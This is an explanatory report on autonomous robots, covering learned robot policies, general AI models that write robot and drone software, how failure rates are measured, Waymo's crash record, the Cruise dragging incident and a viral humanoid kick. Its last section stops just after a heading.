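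Training data for robots usually consists of good demonstrations. Ai and colleagues added failures, runs by earlier models, occasions when a person had to step in, and videos of people doing chores. They labelled robot runs with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in each part. When the robot works, the prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. In laundry folding, adding lower-quality runs improved the model when the runs were labelled, but could make it worse when they weren't.

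Some of the added runs came from specialist policies that an earlier project had improved with reinforcement learning. π0.7 imitates these runs, so it benefits from the specialists' reinforcement learning without needing a reward of its own. It could presumably also learn bad behaviours that the specialists' reward did not penalise.

### What π0.7 could do

On tasks from its training data, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time. Without extra training for each task, it roughly matched the reinforcement-learning specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. It also built more boxes and folded more difficult laundry items per hour than they did. On new tasks, or familiar tasks on a robot that had never done them, its success rate fell to between 60% and 80%.

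The new tasks included scooping rice into a cooker, pressing the plunger of a French press and wiping a pair of headphones. The robot could not do longer tasks from a single request. To cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it needed a person to coach it with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The team then trained the high-level policy on the coach's instructions, and the robot did about as well without the coach. Teaching it the task took only a few spoken lessons and no teleoperation.

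Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say for certain which of these tasks were new to the model. They had not deliberately collected data for them, but similar appliances appeared in their human videos and in outside datasets. They argue that this uncertainty makes little practical difference, because they want the model to recombine familiar skills. That is fair for judging usefulness, but the uncertainty matters more for safety, because a buyer can't tell whether a new job is one where the robot succeeds nine times in ten or one where it fails up to four times in ten.

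The team also tested shirt folding on the UR5e, a pair of long, heavy industrial arms for which they had collected no laundry data. Using subgoal images, π0.7 folded the shirt in 80% of trials. Ten highly experienced operators, who had never folded a shirt with these arms either, managed 80.6% by teleoperation. The result is impressive, but the operators made only three attempts each with no practice, so chance could easily have moved their score by ten points or more. They would probably also have improved with a few hours of training.

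The team also tested whether the robot follows instructions that contradict its training data. Robots in the data always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so the team asked for the reverse. Earlier models struggled, because a model trained on only one behaviour in a scene will often repeat it whatever the instruction. π0.7 did much better, but it depended on the subgoal images to move food from the microwave to the fridge, because the data only showed food moving from the fridge to the microwave.

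All these scores measure how much of the task the robot completed. Box building, for example, counts as a success if the robot folds the box correctly without major damage. A failed run could be a harmless pause or a dangerous swing of the arm, and the success rate is the same either way.

### A hundred thousand hours

Teleoperation is slow and ties up an expensive robot, so some developers collect data without robots. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from people using handheld grippers fitted with sensors. The recordings come from homes, shops, offices, factories and outdoor spaces.

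At that scale, people can't label everything by hand. Xiaomi's software cut the recordings into pieces of equal length, and another AI model described what changed in each, which took about two weeks. The robot model learned to produce motions that lead from the current scene to the described one. A second stage used over 10,000 hours of data from real robots to adapt the model to their arms and to ordinary commands.

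The largest version has 10.5 billion parameters. On RoboCasa365, a simulated benchmark, the system succeeded in 57.6% of attempts, compared with 46.6% for the previous best. On four difficult tasks with real robots, it succeeded 75% of the time after an average of less than ten hours of extra data per task, compared with 40% for Physical Intelligence's older model π0.5. More data and larger models both improved the results, and Xiaomi found no sign that the gains had stopped.

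These figures don't show whether Xiaomi's model is better than π0.7, because the two teams used different tasks. A 57.6% success rate in a hard simulation can't be compared with 90% on familiar jobs. The results do show that a large amount of cheap data can lead to real progress, but the best model on the simulation benchmark was still far from reliable, failing more than two attempts in five.

### Decisions that nobody wrote down

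Engineers still choose the network, the training data, the objective or reward, the labels in the prompt and the settings of the joint controller. But nobody wrote rules for how π0.7 should approach a shirt, where to grip it, when to let go, or what to do if a child reaches across the table.

Sometimes nobody demonstrated the choice either. Human operators often tilted the smaller robot's gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e, π0.7 gripped it from straight above, which suits those arms better. It also bagged shirts with one arm, although the human operators had used one arm to hold the bag open and the other to fill it. These were good decisions, but a bad one could arise in the same way, and it wouldn't appear in the code either.

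This makes an accident much harder to trace than under hand-written control. π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, and no single one corresponds to a rule such as "stop if a hand is near the blade". Engineers can run the model on the recorded images again and change one detail at a time, such as a reflection on the table, to find out what influenced the motion. But the action expert starts from random numbers, so the same images can produce a different motion unless the robot saved those numbers too. At best, such tests explain one accident but don't give a rule that covers the next one.

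The written subtasks and subgoal images make part of the process readable. If the robot opens the microwave instead of the fridge, an engineer can check the log to see whether the high-level policy wrote the wrong subtask or the action expert failed to follow the right one. Engineers can inspect other systems in similar ways. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that writes subtasks about twice a second and judges when each is done, and a policy that predicts upcoming images along with its actions. An engineer could compare the predicted images with what happened.

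However, putting instructions in readable text does not guarantee that the robot will follow them. The team trained π0.7 with parts of the prompt missing at random so that it could work without them, and earlier models often ignored instructions altogether. The "no mistakes" label steers the model towards motions like those in runs where a person had marked no error, but it does not prevent mistakes.

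The behaviour of a learned controller is also harder to predict. A computer can check every combination of 20 true-or-false conditions, but a single colour image at π0.7's resolution of 448 by 448 pixels contains over 600,000 numbers, and the model may process more than twenty images at a time. Developers cannot test every possible input, so they have to test samples and hope that real use resembles them.

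Even a basic design question, such as which kinds of extra training data help, can take extensive testing to answer, because the answer isn't obvious from the design of the networks. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, by Lin, Arora and colleagues, mostly from the Toyota Research Institute, compared 89 policies over 58,000 simulated runs and 2,835 real ones. Image-and-text data and recordings from other types of robot made policies better at new tasks and more robust to changes in lighting, textures and camera settings. Converting the robot's own actions into discrete codes, a method that other developers had adopted, gave no clear benefit.

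The results cover only the changes that the team chose to test. Checks on hand-written rules have the same limit, but engineers can repair one faulty rule without changing the others. They usually repair a learned policy by adding examples and training it again, which can change any of its parameters. New data meant to stop a robot from dropping cups might also change how it handles knives, so the engineers have to repeat the knife tests too.

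## General AI models that program and direct robots

A robot can also gain autonomy without anyone training a policy for it. General AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, learn from large amounts of text, code and images rather than from one robot's movements. They can write a robot's control program and choose its next step, while ordinary controllers move the motors. As with hand-written control, an engineer can read the program after an accident and correct a single line, but finding out why the model wrote that line is harder.

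Language models were planning robots' tasks before ChatGPT was released. In April 2022, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Google researchers released SayCan, a system in which a language model divided a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like getting a rag and going to the spill. Other software produced the movements, because the language model couldn't. The research institute Epoch AI expects general models to do more and more of this planning, and notes that Figure, which builds humanoid robots, already uses OpenAI's models for it.

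### From a request to a movement

Suppose someone plugs a laptop running a general model into an unfamiliar robot dog and asks for a program that finds a ball. The model looks up how the robot's software works, tries to connect, reads the error message and tries again. Once it has a picture from the camera, it writes code that detects the ball and sends commands such as "forward at half a metre per second". The manufacturer's controller turns each command into leg movements, so the model doesn't have to work out how to keep the dog upright.

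The results depend heavily on this division of labour. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several general models with different ways of controlling robots, mostly in simulation.

| Method | What the model produces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Each small movement of a robot arm | Completed 0 to 5.5% of kitchen tasks, depending on the model |
| Written controller | A program that turns sensor readings into motor commands | Best models balanced a robot dog for nearly two seconds; none got a humanoid up from the floor |
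| Training a policy | The reward and training set-up for reinforcement learning | On simple tasks, nearly all models did worse than with a written controller |
| Steering a ready-made policy | Walking speed and direction | Best model scored 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks |

In the direct-control tests, the team paused the simulation whenever a model was calculating. Controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Having a model write a control program avoids this problem because the finished program runs without the model.

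### Project Fetch

In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Each team spent a day trying to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with the team's own program, and finally with no human steering (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025).

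The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot dog and reading the sensors. There are several ways to connect, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method, and still had no connection at lunch. The organisers eventually gave them a hint. But the team without Claude was quicker to write a steering program and to track the dog's position. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects.

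The team with Claude also nearly caused an accident. They told their robot dog to walk at 1 m/s for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the dog and switch it off. The command set only a speed and a time, so the dog would have kept walking regardless of what was in front of it. People made this arithmetic mistake, but a model writing such a command could make a similar one.

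*Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, in place of a team. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had failed to get past connecting to the robot dog when it worked alone. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds to do the four tasks that both teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. With ball detection included, which only the team with Claude had managed, the totals were about 12 minutes for the model and 264 for that team.

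This is a huge improvement in ten months, but it is based on only three trials with one kind of robot. A researcher gave the model no technical help, but did plug in the laptop, type the initial prompt, and approve the model's commands and each move to the next task. Opus 4.7 alone was faster than novices using an older model, but no team of people used Opus 4.7, so it is unclear whether people would still have improved its work.

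The model's program still couldn't make the robot dog fetch the ball. It could get the dog behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but not with enough control to bring it back. People controlling the dog manually could do it after some practice, because they saw the ball roll off course and adjusted the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the hardware wasn't the obstacle.

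### Drone-Bench

Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes a harder test that the company developed with Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco. A model must write software that lets a small drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Rescue teams could use this ability to search for missing people, and others could use it to spy on people. For its benchmark, Drone-Bench, Andon Labs split the job into five subtasks that models attempt in simulation: mapping the office, locating the drone on the map, flying between rooms, detecting the person, and following them.

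A model passes a subtask if it does at least as well as a solution that people at Andon Labs built with the help of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code. Those people were AI experts but not full-time roboticists, so a pass doesn't mean that the model matches a specialist drone engineer.

Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers. The best, Claude Fable 5, beat the baseline on four of the five subtasks in at least one of ten simulations, but its average result beat the baseline on only three. On mapping, the best result was about 47% of the baseline. Across the models, average performance reached a given level about six months after the best runs did. Average results are a better guide to how a drone will perform in use than the best runs developers like to show, because a drone in use can't repeat a flight ten times and keep the best attempt.

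Fable 5 then controlled a real drone. It followed a person more closely than Andon's own software did, but it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. The subtasks depend on each other, so errors in the map carried over into locating and steering the drone. Even if errors didn't carry over, five steps that each work 90% of the time would all succeed only 59% of the time (0.9^5).

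Anthropic argued that mapping was the one missing piece, and that once a model could map, it would suddenly be able to do the whole job. This happened quickly, at least in the benchmark. In September, *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had become the first model to beat the baseline on all five subtasks. If that result reflects best runs and the six-month gap holds, models should pass consistently by about March 2027. But the experiment used slow flight, one floor plan and few people, so even a consistent pass would be little evidence of how a model would perform on a crowded street.

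### Planning drives on Mars

NASA has used a general AI model to plan routes for its Perseverance rover, which nobody can retrieve from Mars. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so engineers can't steer it live. Human planners normally study images of the terrain and set waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave this job to Claude for two drives. NASA reports that the model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

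Before sending the plans, JPL's engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, verifying more than 500,000 variables, and reviewed the route themselves. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, they made only minor changes. For example, they divided the route more precisely in a narrow corridor because ground-level photographs, which Claude had not received, showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly. Sand can end a mission; in 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

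NASA describes the route as made without the input of human route planners, which is true of Claude's draft but not of the plan the rover received. The engineers had also given Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. They estimate that the method will halve planning time. This seems plausible if the drafts stay this good, but two short drives can't show how often a draft would contain a serious mistake.

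The rover's older navigation system also made some decisions, steering around obstacles between waypoints. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows how it chose one path over others during the second drive. A slow planner on Earth and a faster controller on Mars divided the work, much as planners and controllers did in the hybrid robots of the 1990s. The choice of route was at about level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because people had to approve it. People could not veto the steering between waypoints because of the communication delay.

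### Tests by other groups

Other groups have also had AI models write robot software. In *Robot builds a robot's brain*, an AI model wrote all the code for a drone control system with minimal human input, and the system flew a real drone. The paper appeared in 2025, in the same month as the first Project Fetch experiment, when another model working alone couldn't connect to a robot dog. A separate benchmark, *drone bench*, tests models on four problems in building a drone controller from scratch, and recent models succeed more than half the time.

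Models do less well when they steer a drone themselves instead of writing a program. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* found that small open models navigated well but failed to follow the required protocol or end the task. A drone that reaches the right place but doesn't detect that it has finished may keep flying until its battery runs low.

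General AI models have quickly become better at controlling robot arms directly. Robocurve, a start-up that tests AI models on robots, had models place a block in a bowl by choosing the arm's movements themselves. Its co-founder told Understanding Robots that the success rate rose from 5% with Fable 5 to 95% with GPT-6 Astra. Astra also briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot-control models, ahead of Physical Intelligence's older model π0.5. The best score in Berman and colleagues' kitchen tests, published in July, was 5.5%, but by September that was a poor measure of what general models could do with an arm.

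Astra is still slow, though, pausing for seconds at a time to work out the next movement. It is also too large to run on a robot, so the robot would probably need a smaller onboard model in case the internet connection failed.

### Do models go from helping to working alone?

Ilie and colleagues see a pattern in these results: models first help people, then do the work with people's help, and finally do most of it alone. They say the same pattern has already occurred in cybersecurity.

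Connecting to the robot dog and reading its sensors fit the claim best. Claude helped people do both in 2025 and did both without technical help in 2026. However, Project Fetch did not test the middle stage, in which a model does most of the work and people fill the gaps. The Mars drives are a better example of that stage, since Claude drafted the route and engineers corrected it. Nobody has yet shown the next step, a rover that drives on an unchecked plan.

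Other tasks don't fit this pattern. Even with Claude's help, the novices could not make the robot dog fetch by itself, and the newer model failed too. No model got the humanoid to stand up. With the block and the bowl, general models seem to have gone from almost always failing to almost always succeeding, without first becoming useful assistants. People may therefore not see a stage of useful assistance that warns them before models can do a task alone.

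General models can also make a working robot perform worse. Berman and colleagues had general models supervise a vision-language-action model that controlled a robot arm. The arm performed worse with a supervisor than with the vision-language-action model alone, although the best supervisors lowered performance only slightly and helped with tasks that the vision-language-action model couldn't do alone.

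The successful tasks probably all give the model time to compute. A model can test a program, read the error and fix it before the robot moves, and a block stays in place while Astra calculates. A rolling ball or a falling humanoid keeps moving. If so, faster models may help more with time-sensitive tasks than models that plan better.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which tested its own models on tasks it had chosen, with its own staff as the human comparison. It did report the failures, including the wall and the ball. Drone-Bench is somewhat more independent, because Andon Labs ran the tests without giving Anthropic access to the benchmark, and a competitor's model now ranks first. Robocurve has no model to promote, but its business depends on demand for such tests. It writes in its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that the field of robot evaluation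 "barely exists" and that it has run its first pilot of a leading model on a real robot. The most convincing outside check may be JPL's, since its engineers could have lost a rover by approving a bad route.

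## How failures arise and how their rate is measured

On Drone-Bench, errors in the map spoiled the steps that came after it. But a long task is hard even if no step affects the next. If a task has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, then:

probability of finishing the task = pⁿ

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step task only 60.5% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 95.1% of the time. To finish 99% of the time, it can fail on only about one step in 5,000. A video of one successful grasp is therefore weak evidence that a robot can complete a task requiring fifty.

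### When steps affect each other

The formula treats steps as independent. In practice failures often cluster, because one condition affects every step of a run. Suppose a robot does nine runs in ten in good light, where each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the tenth in glare, where each step succeeds 91% of the time. The average is still 99% per step, but the robot finishes about 86% of its tasks instead of the 60.5% given by the formula. In glare it finishes fewer than one in a hundred. An owner who knows only the average will underestimate the robot in good light and badly overestimate it in glare.

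Errors can also build up during a run, as when a policy that imitates people drifts away from its training data. If a task has 50 steps and the chance of failure rises steadily from 0.1% on the first step to 5% on the last, the robot will finish about 27% of its tasks. Someone who tested only the first step, and assumed the later ones were just as reliable, would predict 95.1%.

Recovery works in the other direction. If the robot detects a failed step with probability d and can try once more, the chance of getting past that step becomes:

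p + (1 − p) × d × p

With p = 0.99 and d = 0.9, the success rate is 99.89% per step and 94.7% for the whole task. So one retry helps almost as much as cutting the failure rate of every step tenfold. But a retry only helps if the robot can still undo the failure, which it can after dropping a towel but not after shattering a glass.

Failures are also hard to detect because, as Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foresight*, the same picture can mean different things at different stages of a task. An object resting on the table is normal before a grasp, but after an attempted lift it means the gripper missed. Their detector therefore uses a model that predicts what should follow from the robot's actions. They score it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs it flags and the share of successful runs it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The detector scored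 0.94 on simulated tasks that took about 250 time steps, 0.80 on tasks of about 1,500, and 0.78 on household tasks of more than 8,500. The household tasks also involved driving around, so length may not be the only reason for the drop.

A score of 0.78 would cause a lot of false alarms. Suppose the detector is right 78% of the time on both kinds of run, and 50 of 1,000 runs fail. It flags 39 of the failures, but also 209 runs that were going fine, so about five alarms in six are false. It also misses 11 failures, which the robot then has no chance to correct.

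### When the situation changes

Even an accurate success rate applies only to the conditions of the test. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) distinguishes a policy's demonstrated capability from its reliability in use, where distribution shift is one of the main problems. Researchers measure the effect of distribution shift by changing one condition at a time and recording how far the success rate falls.

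*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) measured how the wording of instructions affects a robot's success rate. It tested five policies on 120 simulated tabletop tasks, ten times each. The best policy, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded 28.0% of the time with the standard instructions and 15.3% with vague ones. The objects and the correct result were the same, so the change in wording alone reduced its success rate by almost half. The 28% is low partly because all five policies were trained on recordings of real robots and never in this simulator.

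The same study varied the lighting and camera positions on two simple tasks. π0.5 succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts under changed lighting, 85% after the team moved the external camera, and 60% after they moved the wrist camera. Its predecessor, π0, succeeded in 70% of attempts in dim light and in none in overexposed scenes, so Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the models were robust to lighting holds for π0.5 but not for π0.

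Those camera results include no baseline with the cameras in their usual place, but *VersaCamVLA* (2026) measured the drop directly, also in simulation. With the cameras in positions that were not in the training data, π0.5's success rate fell by 16 percentage points. The paper's own model, designed for this problem, lost 0.81 points. Bigger camera changes can reduce success much further. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites a test, LIBERO-Plus, in which success fell from over 90% to below 30%.

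Better training does not always make real robots reliable when a camera moves. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy trained on several camera views succeeded at a task with a headphone stand in only 5 of 30 attempts from a new camera position. The paper's method raised this to 14, and succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid. Headphones are thin and need precise alignment, so a small error in judging depth matters more. If someone knocks a camera while cleaning, the robot could therefore fail at one job but still do another.

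Engineers generally cannot test every combination of conditions, but Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) came close for a very small set in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*. They ran a real arm through 2,331 trials covering three tasks, three table heights, three camera positions and up to 121 object positions. Moving the object reduced performance most, followed by moving the camera and then changing the table height. However, this ranking depends on the sizes of the changes, and they moved the camera by about 75 centimetres but the table by only 2.5 centimetres.

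Two of the results should help engineers. Changing two conditions at once did roughly as much damage as the separate effects added together, so testing conditions one at a time can give a decent estimate of the combination. A program that chose the most informative trial to run next usually needed 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100 than random selection. But each trial took about a minute, so the full set took roughly 39 hours, and adding one more condition with ten settings would raise that to about 390 hours.

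Liao and colleagues report that published evaluations usually include fewer than 15 trials per task. Yang and colleagues calculate that with ten trials and a true success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way. A robot's score could therefore drop from 6 out of 10 to 4 out of 10 by chance, even if the robot hasn't changed.

### An hour without a fresh start

In most tests, a person resets the objects after each attempt, so the results don't show how small errors build up. *Habilis-β*, published by Tommoro Robotics in February 2026, describes a vision-language-action model and a test that leaves the robot running for an hour. A humanoid had to repeatedly take objects from two bins and drop them into a box passing on a conveyor belt.

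An intervention is any occasion on which a person must help, correct or stop a robot. Tommoro counted one in two situations. In a timeout, the robot failed to finish a cycle within the time limit, even if it was still moving. In an abort, the operator ended the attempt, for example with the emergency stop. The mean time between interventions is then:

T / K

where T is the length of the run and K is the number of interventions. If a person has to step in 20 times in an hour, the mean time is 3,600 / 20 = 180 seconds. Tommoro reports it alongside the number of tasks the robot completed, since a robot that moves very slowly could go a long time without help and still be useless.

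| Policy and training | Tasks per hour | Seconds between interventions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, ordinary demonstrations | 19 | 46.1 | 19.6% |
| π0.5, play and continuous data | 79 | 94.6 | 67.5% |
| Habilis-β, the same kinds of data and sped-up motion | 124 | 137.4 | 82.7% |

The play data came from people who moved objects around by teleoperation with no set task. The continuous data came from recording the task many times in a row without a reset, so it included the mess that each cycle left for the next. Tommoro's headline comparison is between the first and last rows, where the time between interventions triples. But training π0.5 on the same kinds of data produced more than half of that gain. Habilis-β went about 45% longer between interventions than this better-trained π0.5. That is still useful, though the data seems to matter more than the model.

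Even in the best result, a person had to step in about 26 times an hour. If each reset took a minute, one person could look after at most two such robots.

Making a robot faster can also make it need help more often. In simulation, Tommoro sped up the movements between grasps. The success rate rose slightly, from 76.8% to 78.5%, but the time between interventions fell from 72.4 to 39.2 seconds because the robot made many more attempts in the same time. Which speed is more reliable depends on whether the owner cares about failures per task or per hour.

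The test was a little easier than a real shift, since staff shuffled the objects after five interventions in a row. The measure also gives a harmless timeout the same weight as an emergency stop, and a robot that crushes an object but finishes the cycle on time may not need an intervention. Yang and colleagues saw a similar problem in RoboLab, where robots sometimes grasped the wrong object or dropped something in runs that the benchmark counted as successes. They log such events separately, which is a good idea for any robot that works near people.

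### Harms too rare to count

T / K is undefined when K, the number of events observed, is zero. A robot may still need an intervention after an hour without one, or kill someone after a year without a death. For rare harms, evaluators have to ask how long a machine would need to run without incident before luck became an unlikely explanation for its record.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked this out for self-driving cars. Let r be the number of deaths per mile with human drivers. If a self-driving car were exactly as dangerous, and deaths occurred independently, the chance that it would drive n miles without a death would be:

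(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

To claim with confidence C that the car is safer than human drivers, this chance must be no more than 1 − C. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

In the data used for this estimate, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, divided by the human death rate per mile. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it.

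That distance is enough only if nobody dies. If there is one death, the car would need to drive about 435 million miles by the same reasoning. Measuring its death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that the rate is below a threshold, would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. Developers update their software often, and an update can add a fault that was not present during the earlier miles. Restarting the count after each update would be excessive, because most of the software carries over. But adding up years of driving by many versions overstates the evidence for the newest one. The miles also have to resemble the driving being assessed, because even 300 million miles in sunny weather provide little evidence about driving in snow.

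### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven nearly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, including 50 million in the preceding three months.

Waymo estimates that its cars in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 crashes, the difference between the number Waymo's cars had and an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives the rates as 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres for Waymo and 2.34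 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that is about 183 crashes, compared with roughly 1,020.

Chance alone could hardly explain such a gap. The usual range for a count is plus or minus about twice its square root, so 183 crashes could reflect a long-run average of anywhere from 156 to 210. If the estimate for human drivers is right, the reduction is between 79% and 85%. The result for serious crashes is less certain. A 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, means about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

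The estimate for human drivers is the weaker part of the comparison. Waymo builds it from police reports and traffic figures for the places where its cars drive. It then adds a 32% correction, because people don't report every minor injury crash, while Waymo has to report every collision to the federal government. Without this correction, the reduction would still be around 75%.

The best outside evidence comes from a study of about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles, published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. According to Clubic, injury crashes were 81% less frequent, very close to Waymo's own figure, but in Austin Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher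 than that of human drivers. The study's data end in 2024, so they can't be used to check Waymo's results for later miles.

The critics have several good points. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), the IIHS's president, David Harkey, warns that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Other critics argue that Waymo's new, sensor-laden cars are being compared with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the figures may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This objection matters when judging whether Waymo's software drives better than a person would in an equally modern car, but it matters less to a pedestrian, who shares the street with the cars people actually drive.

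Auto.cz adds that it hardly ever snows where Waymo operates, and that the comparison doesn't fully account for differences such as the time of day. The comparison also leaves out freeways. Waymo offered freeway rides but paused them in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites, according to *Data*, a Tucson news report on the company's record in Phoenix.

Crash counts also depend heavily on how a crash is defined. Federal records count any contact with another vehicle, person or object. Infobae reports that they list 797 crashes involving Waymo's cars in six months, which sounds alarming beside an 82% reduction. But in 43% of Waymo's collisions across all its markets, the impact changed the car's speed by less than one mile per hour.

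Waymo's record on deaths is still inconclusive. Its 271 million miles would have just about met Kalra and Paddock's standard if there had been no deaths. But in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and died after another car hit them. The robotaxi seems to have done little or nothing wrong, but Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, both for its own cars and for the human drivers it compares them with. One death raises the requirement to 435 million miles. Clubic reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

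A system with a low injury rate can still have dangerous faults. Waymo recalled its software in 2024 after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle, and again in 2025 after cars drove into gates and chains. Later in 2025 it issued another recall because cars had passed stopped school buses. A car that passes a stopped school bus when no child is crossing does not add to the injury figures, nor does a stalled fleet that blocks an ambulance. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly complains in Infobae that summary statistics can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases. The answer is to publish both injury rates and unusual failures, since a list of failures without a rate is just as easy to misread.

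### After the first impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her as well, then stopped. Its software then pulled the car over to the side of the road, a manoeuvre that engineers had programmed for use after a collision. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 6 metres, which made her injuries worse.

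Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified it as a side impact. Clearing the lane is sensible after a minor side impact, but staying put was the safe action with a person under the car. Cruise recalled the software of its 950 cars to change this response.

The manoeuvre would have passed most of the checks that engineers can run on a rule, because the error was in the input. If they had tested the manoeuvre on its own, the car would have pulled over neatly every time.

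A crash count would list this incident as one collision with one injury, started by a human driver. Such a count doesn't distinguish the impact, which the robotaxi may not have been able to avoid, from the dragging, which it could have avoided by doing nothing. Investigators need a log of each decision the software made after the first impact and the sensor readings behind it. Developers need to test how their machines behave after something has gone wrong, even though such situations make up a tiny share of the miles driven.

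### Who was in control

Calculating a failure rate for autonomous robots requires deciding which incidents to include. Robots that people steer, robots that repeat programmed motions and robots that choose their own actions can all hurt someone, and the incidents often look the same on video. The self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver at the wheel.

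A video that spread in early June 2026 shows a humanoid robot in a clown wig kicking a child in the stomach at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* identifies the robot as a G1 from the Chinese company Unitree and reports that the child was not seriously hurt. The article uses the case to raise questions about harm by autonomous robots, but gives no evidence that this one was autonomous. It quotes a social media user who asks readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that it was.

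Other accounts suggest that the robot was not acting autonomously. The child's parents said that staff were operating it, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) from RT en Español, a Russian state broadcaster. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) describes such shows as humanoids performing programmed moves. Both accounts could be true, because an operator could have started a programmed kick by pressing a button. But neither the parents' statement nor a general description of these shows is proof, and neither the venue nor Unitree has confirmed how the robot was controlled.

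What would have prevented the injury depends on how the robot was being controlled. If an operator chose when it kicked, they needed a clear view and a rule about distance. If the robot was running a fixed routine, the case resembles the factory deaths, in which a machine continued its motion after a person came within reach, and a barrier would have worked. The incident would reveal a fault in the robot's own decisions only if a learned policy produced the kick. Until someone publishes the robot's control log, the kick can be counted as an injury by a robot but not as a failure by an autonomous one.

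## Limits built into the machine

Nobody can test a learned controller on every input, and it can take hundreds of millions of miles of driving to measure rare harms. So engineers often put a much simpler component between the controller and the motors, and check that component instead of trying to prove that the controller is safe. In a lift, for example, a mechanical brake clamps onto the rails if the car drops too fast, whatever the control computer is doing.

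### Fences, stops and gentle contact

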